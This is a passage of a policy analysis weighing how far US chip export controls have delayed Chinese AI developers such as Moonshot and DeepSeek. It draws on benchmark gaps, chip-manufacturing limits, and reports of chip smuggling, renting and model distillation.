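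In November 2026 the Business Times, a Singaporean newspaper, reported, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost all access to Nvidia chips in foreign data centres. This forecast assumes full enforcement of the November rule, so it is better evidence of what that rule might do than of what earlier controls had done. It also implies that renting those chips had until then spared Moonshot much of this delay.

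The controls have clearly reduced the quality of Huawei's chips. SMIC cannot buy EUV machines, and its best process fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process that Nvidia will use for its next chips. In testimony published by the Hudson Institute, David Feith said that Chinese chips were falling further behind and attributed much of this to the controls. Feith supports the controls, but Epoch AI also expects Nvidia's advantage per chip to grow, from about 7 times to 17.5 times by 2027.

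### Evidence of little delay, or of stimulation

The gap between Chinese and American models did not widen as American companies bought more chips, as it should have if the controls had badly slowed Chinese models. SemiAnalysis scored leading models on tests suited to their time, with the best result of each period set to 100. Meta's open-weight Llama 2 scored 39.9 against 75.7 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. By December 2024, two years after the first chip controls, DeepSeek V3 scored 94.1 against 95.5 for GPT-4o. In Raschka's figures, the lag between Chinese releases and their closed equivalents fell from 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 to 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

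Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* calls it surprising that closed models had not pulled further ahead, given how much more computing power their developers had. It also says that closed models tend to be more robust and useful than open ones with similar scores, so the tests may not measure some of the expected advantage.

Amazon is a useful comparison because it can legally buy any chip it can afford. On 1 December 2026 it published the weights of Ergo, the best American open-weight model. Two days later, Raschka found that Ergo was 177 days behind the closed frontier, almost twice Kimi's lag. Amazon may have spent less on Ergo or aimed for a cheaper model, but its lag shows that a developer can be several months behind even when export controls don't restrict it.

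The Cipher Brief treats DeepSeek-R1 as a sign that the controls backfired by pushing Chinese engineers to do more with fewer chips. Scarcity does give them a strong reason to do so. But American developers can also adopt a published method, and will get more out of it if they have more chips, so efficiency gains help China catch up only until American developers copy them.

It is easier to believe that the controls have stimulated China's chip industry. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* reports that Ren Zhengfei, Huawei's founder, claimed to lead more than 2,000 companies working towards 70 per cent self-sufficiency in semiconductors by 2028. American Affairs, a policy journal, concludes from China's response that the American strategy has already failed. Before releasing its V4 model, DeepSeek let Huawei optimise its chips for it, but did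 not let Nvidia or AMD do the same. Epoch AI thinks such cooperation could start a cycle in which Chinese developers find faults in Huawei's software and Huawei fixes them, though it thinks this cycle is at an early stage.

American Affairs' conclusion seems premature. Ren's figure is a target, and Huawei's falling share of the world's AI computing power is hard to call a successful response. The controls may well have made Chinese firms invest sooner and still left them with fewer good chips than they could have bought without the controls.

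### How smuggling, renting and distillation blur the evidence

In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, a senior White House official, accused Moonshot of acquiring servers with banned Nvidia GB300 chips and using others in Thailand, probably to train its models. He also said Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to build K3 and had changed how it accessed Fable to avoid detection (*Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*, 2026). Nvidia's chief executive disagreed (Stan, *White House*, 2026).

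If Kratsios was right about the chips, K3 is weak evidence of what a Chinese developer can do without them. Those who call the controls useless could point out that Moonshot got the chips anyway, and supporters could reply that it would hardly have taken the risk if Huawei's chips had been good enough. Both would be partly right, because the controls failed to keep the chips from Moonshot but probably left it with fewer than it wanted. Days later, *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4* (Chen, 2026) described the company as seeking more of them for a much larger model.

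Some of the reported quantities are too small to matter. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that Moonshot signed a deal for 32 servers, though Moonshot disputes the documents. At the usual eight chips per server, that would be 256 chips, which at the B200's speed would take about 12 years to train the hypothetical trillion-parameter model described earlier.

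Distilling Fable 5 cannot explain most of what K3 could do. The public could use Fable 5 for only about 19 days (three in June and 16 in July) before Moonshot unveiled K3, because the American government had shut it down in between. Moonshot could still have collected many answers in that time and used them late in training. Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling other American models too, and those could have contributed for longer.

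Distillation lets a follower get closer to the leader without the computing power the leader needed, so the gap is a poor guide to China's own research. Distillers also need a stronger model to copy, and they would have less to learn from if American companies slowed down or kept their best models private.

### How much of the gap the controls explain

Chinese models trail American ones by about three to seven months on most tests, so the evidence supports a delay from the controls of a few months at most. The delay could be much longer only if the gap is larger among unreleased models or if China would otherwise have overtaken the United States. It could also be shorter, because Amazon's lag suggests that part of the gap has other causes.

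The controls probably explain much more of the four-year gap in chips. They kept Huawei from using TSMC's best processes and SMIC from buying EUV machines, and they are now cutting off foreign memory. Nvidia's software and experience would have kept it ahead anyway, though perhaps not by four years.

Moonshot's next major release will be an early test of the November rule. Kimi K3 appeared in July 2026, and the Business Times report implies that Moonshot's major releases normally come about six months apart. If Kimi K4 arrives in early 2027, either the loss of rented chips will have made little difference so far or Moonshot will have found others. A delay into the second half of the year would be the first clear sign that the controls had slowed a leading Chinese developer, unless Moonshot had run into other problems.
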